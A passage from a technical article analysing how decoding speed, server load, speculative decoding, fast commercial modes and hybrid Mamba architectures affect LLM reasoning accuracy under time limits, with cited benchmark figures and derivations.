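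Providers choose a point on this trade-off, and one that suits chat may not suit reasoning. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives a typical target for interactive services of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. That is fast enough for a person reading along, but it lets a model generate few reasoning tokens before a deadline.

*Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures the trade-off between throughput and per-user speed on real hardware. It reports the highest throughput at several per-user speeds, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The throughput figures appear to count prompt tokens as well as generated ones.

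| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Throughput per GPU (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,973 | $0.036 |
| 100 | 5,863 | $0.055 |
| 150 | 3,931 | $0.083 |
| 200 | 2,558 | $0.13 |

Making each stream four times as fast cuts the GPU's total throughput by 71% and makes each token cost 3.6 times as much. Newer hardware changes this trade-off. At 50 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's B200 handles 44,489 tokens per second in total at $0.011 per million, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*.

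### What a busy server does to a deadline

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured how load affects answers with a deadline. They ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM on one A6000 GPU and tested it on 36 fixed cases, in which it had to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. The system rejected the sample if no valid answer arrived within 45 seconds.

Requests arrived in simultaneous bursts of 8 or 56. Six requests in each burst counted toward the results, and either all six used thinking or all six answered directly. The other two or 50 only created load, and always used thinking. Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 separate server sessions, which gave 72 scored answers for each combination of load and mode. These are the averages for the thinking answers:

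| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before sending | 0.13 s | 0.71 s |
| Sending to first token | 1.95 s | 9.33 s |
| Generating the answer | 37.29 s | 77.37 s |
| Total time | 39.37 s | 87.41 s |
| Tokens per answer | 1,359 | 1,430 |
| Speed of each answer (tokens/s) | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Server output over the whole burst (tokens/s) | 140 | 438 |
| Valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

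The server's output tripled, but the number of valid thinking answers that arrived on time fell from 57 of 72 to one. Of the 48 extra seconds, 40 came during generation. Slower decoding accounts for about 38 of those 40 seconds, and slightly longer answers account for the rest.

The formula n = r(T − t0) gives similar results. About 1,540 tokens fit into 45 seconds at low load (8 requests), but only about 610 at high load (56 requests), where the median thinking answer had about 1,260. Based on the actual length of each answer, 75% should arrive on time at low load, and 80.6% did. At high load, 11% should, but only 1.4% did, because start times and speeds varied between requests. Estimates based on average speeds can therefore overstate how many answers a busy server delivers on time.

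Barazandeh and colleagues also estimated speeds from moments when the server was only generating text. As active requests increased from one to 49–56, total output rose from 39 to 938 tokens per second, while each request slowed from 39 to 18. Output over a whole burst was much lower than 938 because the server also read prompts and fewer requests were active toward the end.

Memory traffic can explain most of this slowdown. Qwen3-8B reads about 15 GB of weights per step, and the A6000's memory delivers 768 GB per second, so one request can generate at most about 50 tokens per second. The prompts averaged about 2,200 tokens. Once a request has generated another 500, its cache takes up about 0.4 GB, and 52 caches take up 21 GB, more than the weights. Reading the weights and caches together, 36 GB in all, takes 47 milliseconds per step. That limits each request to 21 tokens per second, close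 to the measured 18.

Direct answers were only seven tokens long, so a low per-stream speed hardly slowed them. Their average time rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds, mostly because of the wait for the first token, but all met the deadline. In a separate test with 56 requests, switching 42 background requests from direct answers to thinking delayed the monitored direct answers by only 0.15 seconds.

The late answers also made the system's decisions worse. On a scale where accepting a good sample is worth 1, accepting a bad one −1 and rejecting a sample about 0, direct answers averaged 0.281 with both 8 and 56 requests. Thinking answers averaged 0.194 with 8 requests and about zero with 56, so the gap widened by 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.255). With 8 requests, the thinking answers were slightly better than the direct ones if lateness is ignored, but a fifth of them were late.

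Bursts of 56 simultaneous requests are an extreme case. When the researchers instead simulated up to 56 laboratories sending requests at their own pace, with thinking turned off, no lasting queue formed, but the time per token rose from 27–30 to 42–70 milliseconds. A server without a queue may therefore generate each answer much more slowly than an idle one.

A large commercial service can handle much more load from one customer. In another test in the paper, sending Claude Haiku 5.5 five requests per second instead of one every two seconds didn't raise the median response time. But in one of the three busier periods, the slowest tenth of direct answers took more than 4.6 seconds, while that cutoff was 1.4 to 1.9 seconds in the other periods.

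### Speeds and prices in late 2026

At standard speed, leading models generate a little over 50 tokens per second. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 54 for GPT-6 Astra at max effort and 54.1 for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic sell a faster mode for some models. On its *Fast mode* page, Anthropic promises up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, but not a shorter wait for the first token.

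OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also offers speeds up to 2.5 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second, but it calculates this from the median request in each five-minute period. Many individual requests could therefore be slower, which matters for a system that has to meet every deadline.

Specialized chips are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard speed, on hardware from Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips have far more memory bandwidth than a GPU. Running the 32-billion-parameter model from above at 750 tokens per second would take 48 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the combined bandwidth of 14 H100s. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says the mode was initially open only to selected customers.

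gpt-oss-120b is useful for comparing hardware because many companies serve the same open weights. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 1,647 tokens per second at Cerebras, 701 at SambaNova and 473 at Groq, all of which design their own chips. The fastest of 16 providers was about 30 times as fast as the slowest, which implies about 55 tokens per second for the slowest.

The table shows how long it takes at each of these speeds to generate 17,740 tokens, the average length of an AIME answer from Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking. The times exclude the wait for the first token.

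| Service | Tokens per second | Time for 17,740 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, standard | 54 | 329 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | over 80 (guaranteed median) | under 222 s |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | up to 135 (2.5 × 54) | at least 131 s |
| gpt-oss-120b, Groq | 473 | 38 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | at least 24 s |
| gpt-oss-120b, Cerebras | 1,647 | 11 s |

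Faster modes now typically cost twice as much per token. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at standard speed, and $8 and $40 in fast mode. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, lists GPT-6 Astra's prices as $10 and $50 at standard speed and $20 and $100 in Fast mode. It puts the speedup at up to 2.5 times, while OpenAI put it at up to 2 times when it announced the model.

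The premium used to be much higher. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup. Today's premium is close to what the H100 measurements suggest, where going from 50 to 125 tokens per second per user would raise the cost per token about 1.9-fold, although the commercial services use different models and hardware.

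Barazandeh and colleagues compared the two speeds of Claude Opus 5.5 on 480 laboratory decisions. The median response time was 4.68 seconds at standard speed and 2.08 seconds in the faster mode, a 2.25-fold difference that includes the wait for the first token. The average cost per decision rose from 1.9 to 3.8 cents. Using the extra speed to think longer would cost even more, because generating 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price makes the output five times as expensive.

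Price and speed are less closely linked across providers. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 providers on the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It also reports their accuracy on three other tests as a percentage of a reference service's score.

| Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Relative accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
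| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 | 92% | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | $0.49 | 99% | 2.2% |
| Groq | 3.7 | $0.32 | 90% | 4.7% |
| Crusoe | 4.9 | $0.12 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | 6.3 | $0.21 | 78% | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 11.0 | $0.07 | 100% | 11.9% |
| Together AI | 16.6 | $0.35 | 81% | 7.3% |

Cerebras is about 12 times as fast as CoreWeave and costs 10.5 times as much per task. But Crusoe is faster and cheaper than Google Vertex and Together AI, so a buyer can sometimes get more speed without paying more. CoreWeave's failure rate is also a problem under a deadline, because a failed request may leave no time to retry.

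Differences of a few points in relative accuracy may be noise, since one provider scored 104%. The scores of 78% and 81% are less likely to be noise, and may come from different settings, software or compression. Switching to a faster provider can therefore change the model's accuracy.

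## How much accuracy does faster decoding buy the same model?

If f(n) is a model's accuracy with n tokens, and n = r(T − t0) tokens fit into a time budget of T seconds, then doubling the decoding speed r doubles n. At a fixed deadline, the gain in accuracy is

f(2n) − f(n),

which is what the same model would gain from twice the token budget. An accuracy curve measured on one machine therefore also gives the value of a faster machine.

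### Where extra speed helps

Decoding s times faster raises accuracy by f(sn) − f(n). Where each doubling of tokens adds b points, this gain equals b × log₂ s. Raising the decoding speed r by 1% adds about 0.01 × n × f′(n), where f′(n) is the slope of the curve at n. Faster decoding helps most where accuracy climbs steeply with each doubling, and adds nothing on the plateau.

In the model of required lengths, each problem needs a certain number of thinking tokens. If n tokens fit in the time limit, doubling the decoding speed adds the solvable problems that need between n and 2n tokens to those solved. The table uses the earlier example, with a median of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, and sets t0 to two seconds. It shows accuracy as a percentage of the ceiling.

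| Deadline | Tokens at 60 per second | Accuracy | Tokens at 120 per second | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 120 | 0.3% | 240 | 2% | 2 |
| 20 s | 1,080 | 28% | 2,160 | 53% | 25 |
| 60 s | 3,480 | 70% | 6,960 | 88% | 18 |
| 180 s | 10,680 | 95% | 21,360 | 99% | 4 |
| 600 s | 35,880 | 99.7% | 71,760 | 99.97% | 0.3 |

The same upgrade raises accuracy by 25 points with a 20-second deadline but barely changes it with a ten-minute one. It also helps little at four seconds, because even 240 tokens are too few for most of these problems. Doubling the deadline to eight seconds instead would help more, allowing 360 tokens, because a faster decoder doesn't shorten the wait for the first token.

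The effort settings of current models allow a rough estimate for real tasks. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5 scores 39 with 15,000 tokens per task, 48 with 46,000 and 51 with 73,000, its maximum setting. At 54 tokens per second, 15,000 tokens take a little under five minutes. A fast mode with 2.5 times the speed would produce 37,500 tokens in the same time, enough for a score of about 46, or seven points more. A user who can already wait 14 minutes for 46,000 tokens would gain only three points, because the fast mode could then generate more tokens than even the maximum setting uses. (This treats all of the time as text generation, although some of the tasks involve tools.)

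The derivation assumes that the faster system's outputs are as good as the slower one's, which may be wrong if the speed comes from compressed weights or a different provider. It also assumes a constant speed, but a speed-up measured on short answers may not hold for long ones. Finally, it assumes that the time limit cuts some reasoning chains short.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding can speed up a single chain without changing the model's weights or, in theory, the quality of its output. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model, called the target, checks them all at once. Reading the weights takes most of the time in decoding one chain, so checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one.

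Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe the procedure:

1. The draft model proposes γ tokens, one after another.
2. In a single pass, the target computes its own probabilities for each of these γ positions and for the next one.
3. The program goes through the proposals in order. If the draft model gave a token the probability q and the target gives it p, the program keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q).
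4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining proposals. It draws a replacement token using the differences p − q, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to add up to 1.
5. If the program keeps all γ proposals, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities.

Each pass therefore yields between 1 and γ + 1 tokens.

A small example shows why the output doesn't change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The target model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the program keeps it with probability 60/80, so A appears 60% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the program rejects A and replaces it with B. The draft model proposes B 20% of the time, and the program always keeps it. B therefore appears 40% of the time, as it would without the draft model.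 The same argument works for any draft model, so a bad one reduces speed but not accuracy.

This guarantee concerns probabilities, so two runs with random sampling can still produce different texts. It may also be less exact in practice. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) reports that speculative decoding often scores lower than the target model alone, and attributes this mainly to floating-point errors, the tiny rounding differences in a computer's arithmetic. But there is no obvious reason why rounding would favor wrong answers, so a consistent loss might also come from software faults. Some systems deliberately loosen the rule in step 3 to keep more proposals. The guarantee then no longer applies, and *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) finds that responses get longer.

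The speed-up depends on how often the program keeps a proposal. Let α be the average probability of keeping one, and assume that it is the same at every position and independent of the other positions. The expected number of tokens per pass is then

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α).

Running the draft model also takes time. If one of its steps takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the whole cycle takes 1 + γc times as long as an ordinary step, and the speed-up is

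(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc)).

Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the draft for QwQ-32B, with an α of 0.781. If time is proportional to size, c is 7/32, or about 0.22. Four drafted tokens then give 3.2 tokens per pass, but the four draft steps take almost as long as the pass, so the predicted speed-up is only about 1.7. The best speed-up they measured for this pair was 1.64.

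The next table shows how the formula's value changes with the number of drafted tokens. The last column assumes a draft model with the same α and a c of 0.05.

| Drafted tokens γ | Tokens per pass | Speed-up with the 7B draft | Speed-up with c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.66 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.73 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.69 | 2.82 |
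| 8 | 4.1 | 1.48 | 2.91 |

With the 7B draft, proposing more than three or four tokens makes decoding slower again, and Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern. In Leviathan and colleagues' experiments, c was always below 0.05 because the draft models were typically about a hundred times smaller than the targets. They measured speed-ups of 2 to 3 times on an 11-billion-parameter model. But a much smaller draft model usually guesses less well, so α would probably fall along with c.

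Speculation also takes extra arithmetic, because the target processes proposals that the program then rejects. Using the 7B draft with four proposals takes about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary decoding, according to another formula in the same paper. The extra arithmetic adds little time on an idle GPU, but a server that already batches many requests has less spare computing capacity, so its speedup may be smaller.

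Mixture-of-experts models may also gain less, because the extra tokens in each pass use additional experts, as extra chains do in a batch. *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) calculates that, for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 80 mathematics questions, the speed-up would level off at a factor of about 2.34 even if the program always drafted the ideal number of tokens. Allowing more than six drafted tokens hardly helped, because guesses further ahead are less likely to be right.

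### The same deadline with and without speculation

Wang and colleagues tested how this kind of speed-up affects accuracy under a time limit. They ran five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each paired with a smaller draft model or draft module, on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They controlled thinking length with budget forcing and compared methods by both elapsed time and tokens. The experiments represent a personal computer or workstation handling few simultaneous requests, where the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity.

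The most detailed results are for s1.1-32B on MATH-500, with the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 serving as the draft model. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Time, ordinary decoding | Time, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 75.0% | 96.2 s | 55.5 s |
| 2,048 | 83.4% | 157.9 s | 91.1 s |
| 4,096 | 84.9% | 280.6 s | 161.9 s |
| 8,192 | 85.4% | 419.5 s | 241.9 s |

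With about 96 seconds available, the model has time for a 1,024-token limit under ordinary decoding and scores 75.0%. Speculative decoding allows a 2,048-token limit in the same time and raises the score to 83.4%, a gain of 8.4 points. The gain falls to 1.5 points with about 160 seconds (83.4% to 84.9%) and 0.5 points with about 280 seconds (84.9% to 85.4%). Accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points, so only the first gain clearly exceeds the noise. The speed-up is the same in all three cases, but the gains shrink because raising the token limit improves accuracy much less when the limit is already high.

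The times in this table are longer than you would expect from the token limits. At 22.7 tokens per second, the speed Wang and colleagues give for a single chain, 1,024 tokens take 45 seconds, less than half the listed time. The final answer probably accounts for part of the difference, since it seems not to count toward the limit. The paper reports an output of about 2,500 tokens for a score of 83.3%, apparently in the runs with the 2,048-token limit.

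The model also seems to have run more slowly than 22.7 tokens per second. Up to a limit of 4,096 tokens, each additional 1,024 tokens took about 61 seconds, or 16.7 tokens per second. The same trend implies about 35 seconds at a limit of zero, enough for an answer of almost 600 tokens. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens added only 139 seconds, so many chains probably finished before reaching the higher limit.

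Because of the fixed 35 seconds, doubling the token limit from 1,024 to 2,048 made the whole response take only 1.64 times as long. Speculative decoding was 1.73 times as fast, which was enough to allow the doubled limit.

That factor of 1.73 is the same at all four limits, and the average accuracies with and without speculation agree to a tenth of a point. Separate runs with random sampling would rarely match so closely. Wang and colleagues may have measured the speed-up once and applied it to the ordinary results. In that case, the table is a good illustration of the derivation, but it doesn't test whether speculative decoding preserves accuracy. (Their highest scores came from combining speculation with several chains at once.)

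### More GPUs and built-in drafting

In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) looked at other ways to speed up reasoning on MATH-500, using models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and outputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy improved with time, but by less and less until it levelled off. They contrast this with earlier work in which accuracy rises linearly with the number of tokens, but plots of that kind often have a logarithmic axis.

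They also tried speculative decoding without a draft model. The program searches the existing text for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes the five tokens that followed it. This lookup consistently made responses faster, perhaps because reasoning chains often repeat expressions from earlier steps.

Splitting each layer's weights across several GPUs (tensor parallelism) was less successful. With four GPUs, the 14-billion-parameter model ran only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each token took about 2.4 times as much GPU time. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were slower on several GPUs than on one. The GPUs have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and when a small model generates a single chain, this exchange can take longer than reading the weights.

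Many newer models come with their own drafting component. In multi-token prediction, the developers train a small module or companion model to predict several upcoming tokens, which the main model then checks. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) measured the speedup for a small Gemma 4 model on one A10G GPU, with two tokens drafted per cycle. On reasoning prompts, each cycle produced about 2.6 tokens, and decoding was 2.1 times as fast. The speedup was less than 2.6 mainly because each cycle took about 20% longer than an ordinary decoding step (2.6 divided by 1.2 is about 2.2).

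Multi-token prediction cut the median time for a valid reasoning answer from 8.5 to 4.1 seconds, with a median length of 811 tokens in both cases. In five seconds, ordinary decoding would produce about 475 tokens and multi-token prediction about 1,010, so only the faster system would finish a typical answer. Of 60 answers in each group, 57 were valid with ordinary decoding and 52 with multi-token prediction. That gap could easily be chance, especially as the experiment used only three reasoning prompts, each repeated 20 times.

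Larger models show similar speed-ups. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured six open models on eight A100 GPUs. Built-in multi-token prediction made three Qwen models 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast, and separate draft models made the other three 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast. The model with the largest speed-up, 2.86 times, accepted the smallest share of proposed tokens, 20.7%, because its draft model proposed 15 at a time. Accepting a fifth of 15 tokens yields more tokens per pass than accepting 70% of three.

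### Drafting the answer while the model is still thinking

A model can also start on its answer before it has finished reasoning. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026), the program copies the request partway through the chain of thought and inserts the end-of-thinking marker into the copy. The model then drafts an answer from the copy while it continues reasoning in the original. When the reasoning is complete, the model checks the draft in one pass, keeps the beginning up to the point where it fails the acceptance test, and writes the rest. The program also looks for later passages of the draft that it can reuse.

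This method cut the total time by 2.9% to 24.1% in tests with two small models on programming and other structured tasks. The largest reduction was on long programs, where one model's average time fell from 79.2 to 59.9 seconds. The smallest was on short functions, where the other model's time fell from 26.4 to 25.2 seconds. Reasoning took 20.9 seconds in that case, and the method doesn't speed it up.

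For competition mathematics, the gain would be very small. If the answer makes up 5% of the tokens, even a perfect draft saves only about 5% of the time, which would add less than a tenth of a doubling to the thinking time.

Reusing later passages is also only approximately lossless. The program accepts a token there if it is the target model's most probable one, which can change the output when the model normally samples at random. In a test on the long programs, the exact part of the method alone reduced the time by 7.9% and the approximate part alone by 24.1%, so most of the benefit comes from the part without a strict guarantee.

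### What a given speed-up is worth

The formula b × log₂ s converts these speed-ups into points of accuracy, where s is the speed-up and b is the number of points gained per doubling. The table uses b = 5, typical of frontier models between low and high effort, and b = 2, closer to what Claude Fable 5.1 gains near its top setting. These estimates assume that the deadline limits how long the model can think and that the user raises the effort setting or token budget to fill the time.

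| Method | Speed-up | Doublings | Gain at 5 points per doubling | Gain at 2 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B draft for QwQ-32B | 1.64 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Four GPUs, 14B model | 1.7 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Multi-token prediction, small Gemma 4 | 2.1 | 1.07 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Commercial fast mode | up to 2.5 | 1.32 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 14 | 3.81 | 19.0 | 7.6 |

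The last row is probably too optimistic, because few accuracy curves stay straight over almost four doublings. The lower slope also fits the small AIME model trained by You and colleagues, which gained at most about 2.2 points per doubling of the token limit. A 1.64-fold speed-up would therefore add at most 1.6 points, less than one question on a 30-question exam.

### Tests in which the world keeps moving

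In the experiments so far, the time limit only determines how long the model may think. Several benchmarks from late 2026 place a model in a game or a simulated workplace that keeps changing while the model generates text. A faster system can do better there without thinking longer, because it can act more often and on more recent information.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games that a model plays through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. They could slow down the game's clock and leave everything else unchanged. For the model, a game that runs 16 times as slowly is like having a system that is 16 times as fast, including the time to first token and the delivery of screenshots. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra at "xhigh" effort:

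| Game speed | Games solved | Gain per doubling of available time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | |
| 4 times slower | 17% | 4 |
| 16 times slower | 48% | 15.5 |
| 64 times slower | 57% | 4.5 |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% | |

The curve has the same S shape as the one for required lengths. At normal speed, Astra is near the flat lower end, so it would probably win only a few more games in a mode that doubled its speed. The score rises fastest between 4 and 16 times the available time. With 100 games, the standard error of each score is about 3 to 5 points, so the slopes are rough, but the jump from 17% to 48% is clear.

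More thinking also helped only when Astra had time for it. At normal speed, Astra solved 8% of the games at low effort and 9% at xhigh. With the games slowed 64-fold, it solved 42% and 57%. Letting Astra write scripts that monitor the screen and click automatically raised its score at normal speed from 9% to 31%, a larger gain than it got from slowing the games fourfold.

The effect of a running clock varies with the task. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower in all six types of game when the clock kept running than when it paused for the model. Jev, a faster decision model, scored lower in five of them. The exception was Bird, where response time may matter less because a model can plan a series of flaps in advance.

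*Realtime-Bench* (2026) separates a model's behavior from the speed of the service that runs it. One of its clocks counts a fixed amount of time for each generated token instead of the measured delay. Under this clock, models designed to process a continuous stream fell behind the others, so part of their success under a real clock may have come from faster serving.

*RoboClock* provides the cleanest test of decoding speed. In it, models control a simulated two-armed robot in 60 tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at assumed speeds from 35 to 3,000 tokens per second. For each response, they divided the number of tokens by the assumed speed and advanced the simulation by that many seconds before the robot acted.

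Astra's success rate rose with decoding speed from 5.7% to 18.0%, an average of about 1.9 points per doubling of speed. On tasks that require reacting to a sudden event, it rose from 6.2% to 26.3%. The gains shrank above 1,000 tokens per second, as the overall success rate approached the 19.0% that Astra achieved with the world paused.

Astra succeeded in 3.0% of attempts with the real delays of OpenAI's service, a lower rate than at a simulated 35 tokens per second. The simulated delay covers only token generation, so the gap may come from the wait for the first token and other delays. If so, faster decoding alone would help less in practice than the simulation suggests.

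The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a weaker open model that succeeded in only 5.8% of attempts with the world paused. Its success rate stayed near zero at every speed.

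## Can a faster but less accurate system win under the same clock?

Lossless speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing the quality of its answers. Many other methods make a model faster but also less accurate, so the extra tokens it can generate within the time limit first have to make up for that loss.

### The break-even condition

Let f be the accuracy curve of the original model, g the curve of the faster version and s the speed-up. If the original generates n tokens before the deadline, the faster version generates about sn, and it wins if g(sn) > f(n). Subtracting g(n) from both sides gives

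g(sn) − g(n) > f(n) − g(n).

The left side is the accuracy that the faster version gains from the extra tokens. The right side is the accuracy it loses when both write the same number of tokens. If the faster version gains b points per doubling and loses d points at equal length, it breaks even at a speed-up of

s = 2^(d/b).

With b = 5, a system that loses 5 points of accuracy must be twice as fast to compensate, and one that loses 10 points must be four times as fast. With b = 2, even a 5-point loss requires 5.7 times the speed. For a system that samples many answers and votes, the same condition applies to the number of samples.

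The result also depends on the deadline. The next table uses the required lengths from the earlier example, with the same settings. The original runs at 60 tokens per second and can solve 80% of the problems. The faster version runs at 120 and can solve 70%.

| Deadline | Original | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 22% | 37% |
| 60 s | 56% | 62% |
| 180 s | 76% | 69% |
| 600 s | 80% | 70% |

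The faster version leads until about 90 seconds. After that, its lower maximum accuracy matters more than its speed, and making it even faster would not help.

### Models with a fixed-size memory

An ordinary transformer's key-value cache grows as the chain of thought gets longer. A Mamba layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it with every token. This summary takes the same time to read however long the chain is, but it can lose details, so hybrid models keep a few ordinary attention layers.

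The time saved depends on how many chains run together. Llama-3.2-3B has about 6.4 GB of weights in 16-bit form, and a chain of 1,024 tokens adds about 0.12 GB of cache. Removing the whole cache would cut memory traffic by only 2% with one such chain, but by more than 80% with 256 chains, whose caches total 30 GB.

Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Slow, Fast*, converted the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 into pure Mamba and hybrid models, training the new models on 8 billion tokens of text to imitate the originals. They then timed all the models on one H100 with 512-token prompts and completions, excluding the time spent processing the prompt.

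The 3-billion-parameter hybrid took 11.6 seconds to generate 512 completions. The original Llama ran out of memory when generating all 512 at once, and two batches of 256 took it 58.8 seconds in total. The hybrid also generated each completion faster, at about 44 tokens per second compared with 17 for Llama.

To measure accuracy, the researchers sampled many short solutions to problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K. With the same number of samples, the converted models solved slightly fewer problems than the originals. But they generated more samples in the same time, which gave them higher coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) for most time budgets. The paper gives two figures for the time saved at equal quality, a factor of 2.5 in its introduction and nearly half the time in its discussion of coverage.

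The converted models compared less well with the originals under majority voting, which needs no checker. At the longer time budgets, the original Llama was more accurate than converted models of the same size, as in the table above. But the 3-billion-parameter hybrid was both faster and more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter Llama. A faster design can therefore improve accuracy within the same time limit by making room for a larger model.

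The accuracy loss may not be permanent. After further training on mathematics solutions, the hybrids surpassed the original Llamas, while fine-tuning the Llamas on the same kind of data made almost no difference. However, Paliotta and colleagues note that their Llama code lacked some memory optimizations that serving software offers for transformers, so the speed advantage may be smaller in practice. The completions were also much shorter than a reasoning model's chains. Longer completions should favor Mamba on speed, but errors in the summary could also do more harm over that length.

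### What the seconds in M1 measure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to long reasoning in *M1*. They compared M1, a 3-billion-parameter hybrid that has 6 attention layers out of 28, with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In single attempts, averaged over 64 runs, M1 scored lower than the transformer on all three benchmarks: 22.0% against 23.5% on AIME 2025, 23.0% against 28.9% on AIME 2024, and 81.7% against 83.9% on MATH-500. But when they plotted accuracy on AIME 2025 against generation time, M1 was ahead at four of the five maximum lengths they tested.

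The times on that axis are the length of one chain divided by the model's total throughput across many chains running together, so they don't show how long a user would wait. For each model, the researchers increased the number of simultaneous chains until total throughput peaked, at 15,169 tokens per second for M1 and 7,263 for the transformer. On this measure, an 8,192-token chain takes 0.54 seconds for M1 and 1.13 seconds for the transformer.

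No chain could finish in about half a second. M1 has about 6 GB of weights in 16-bit form, so an H100, which the researchers used for their speed tests, can generate at most about 560 tokens per second for one chain. At that speed, 8,192 tokens take almost 15 seconds. The half second is each chain's share of the server's time. If b chains run together, each takes b times its share to finish, so with 256 chains each would take 138 seconds.

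The transformer could even come out ahead if the actual wait were measured. A model with a smaller memory per chain can usually run more chains before its total output peaks. If M1 peaked at 512 chains and the transformer at 128, each M1 chain would take 277 seconds and each transformer chain 144, even though M1's server produces twice as many tokens per second. The transformer should also be faster with a single chain, because it has only about half as many weights to read. Wang, Li and colleagues say only that M1's speed is comparable at shorter lengths.

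Two of their findings hold up:

- M1 is much faster than a transformer *of the same size* on a busy server. The researchers timed whole batches of 512 chains with 4,096 tokens each, and M1 finished about three times as fast as Llama-3.2-3B. With 128 chains it was at least twice as fast, and 2.64 times as fast at the longest length. Every chain in these batches arrives sooner, so this is a real reduction in waiting time.
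- M1 gets more accuracy out of a second of *server* time at most of the lengths tested. This matters for the cost of an answer.

The researchers also claim that M1 is more accurate in a fixed time with majority voting. This is roughly right for someone who generates enough samples to fill a whole server. But they place 32 samples at about 16 seconds, which is close to the minimum time for one chain running alone, so their plots don't establish that M1 gives one user a better answer by a deadline. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the transformer's base model was trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics, while M1's whole training used fewer than 50 billion tokens.

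### Newer hybrids

*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) converted two stronger reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, by replacing 27 of the 36 attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.4% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Hybrid version | 92.0% | 52.5% | 40.4% |
| MiMo-7B | 97.0% | 73.3% | 67.9% |
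| Hybrid version | 93.8% | 65.4% | 47.5% |

Throughput roughly doubled when the server handled the largest number of requests. If each chain also ran twice as fast, the hybrids would break even on MATH-500 where a doubling of tokens adds 3 to 4 points, which is plausible under a tight deadline. On AIME 2024, a doubling would have to add 21 points for the Qwen hybrid and 8 for the MiMo hybrid. Only the steepest part of an accuracy curve rises that fast. (These losses come from long chains, and the gap may be different at shorter lengths.)

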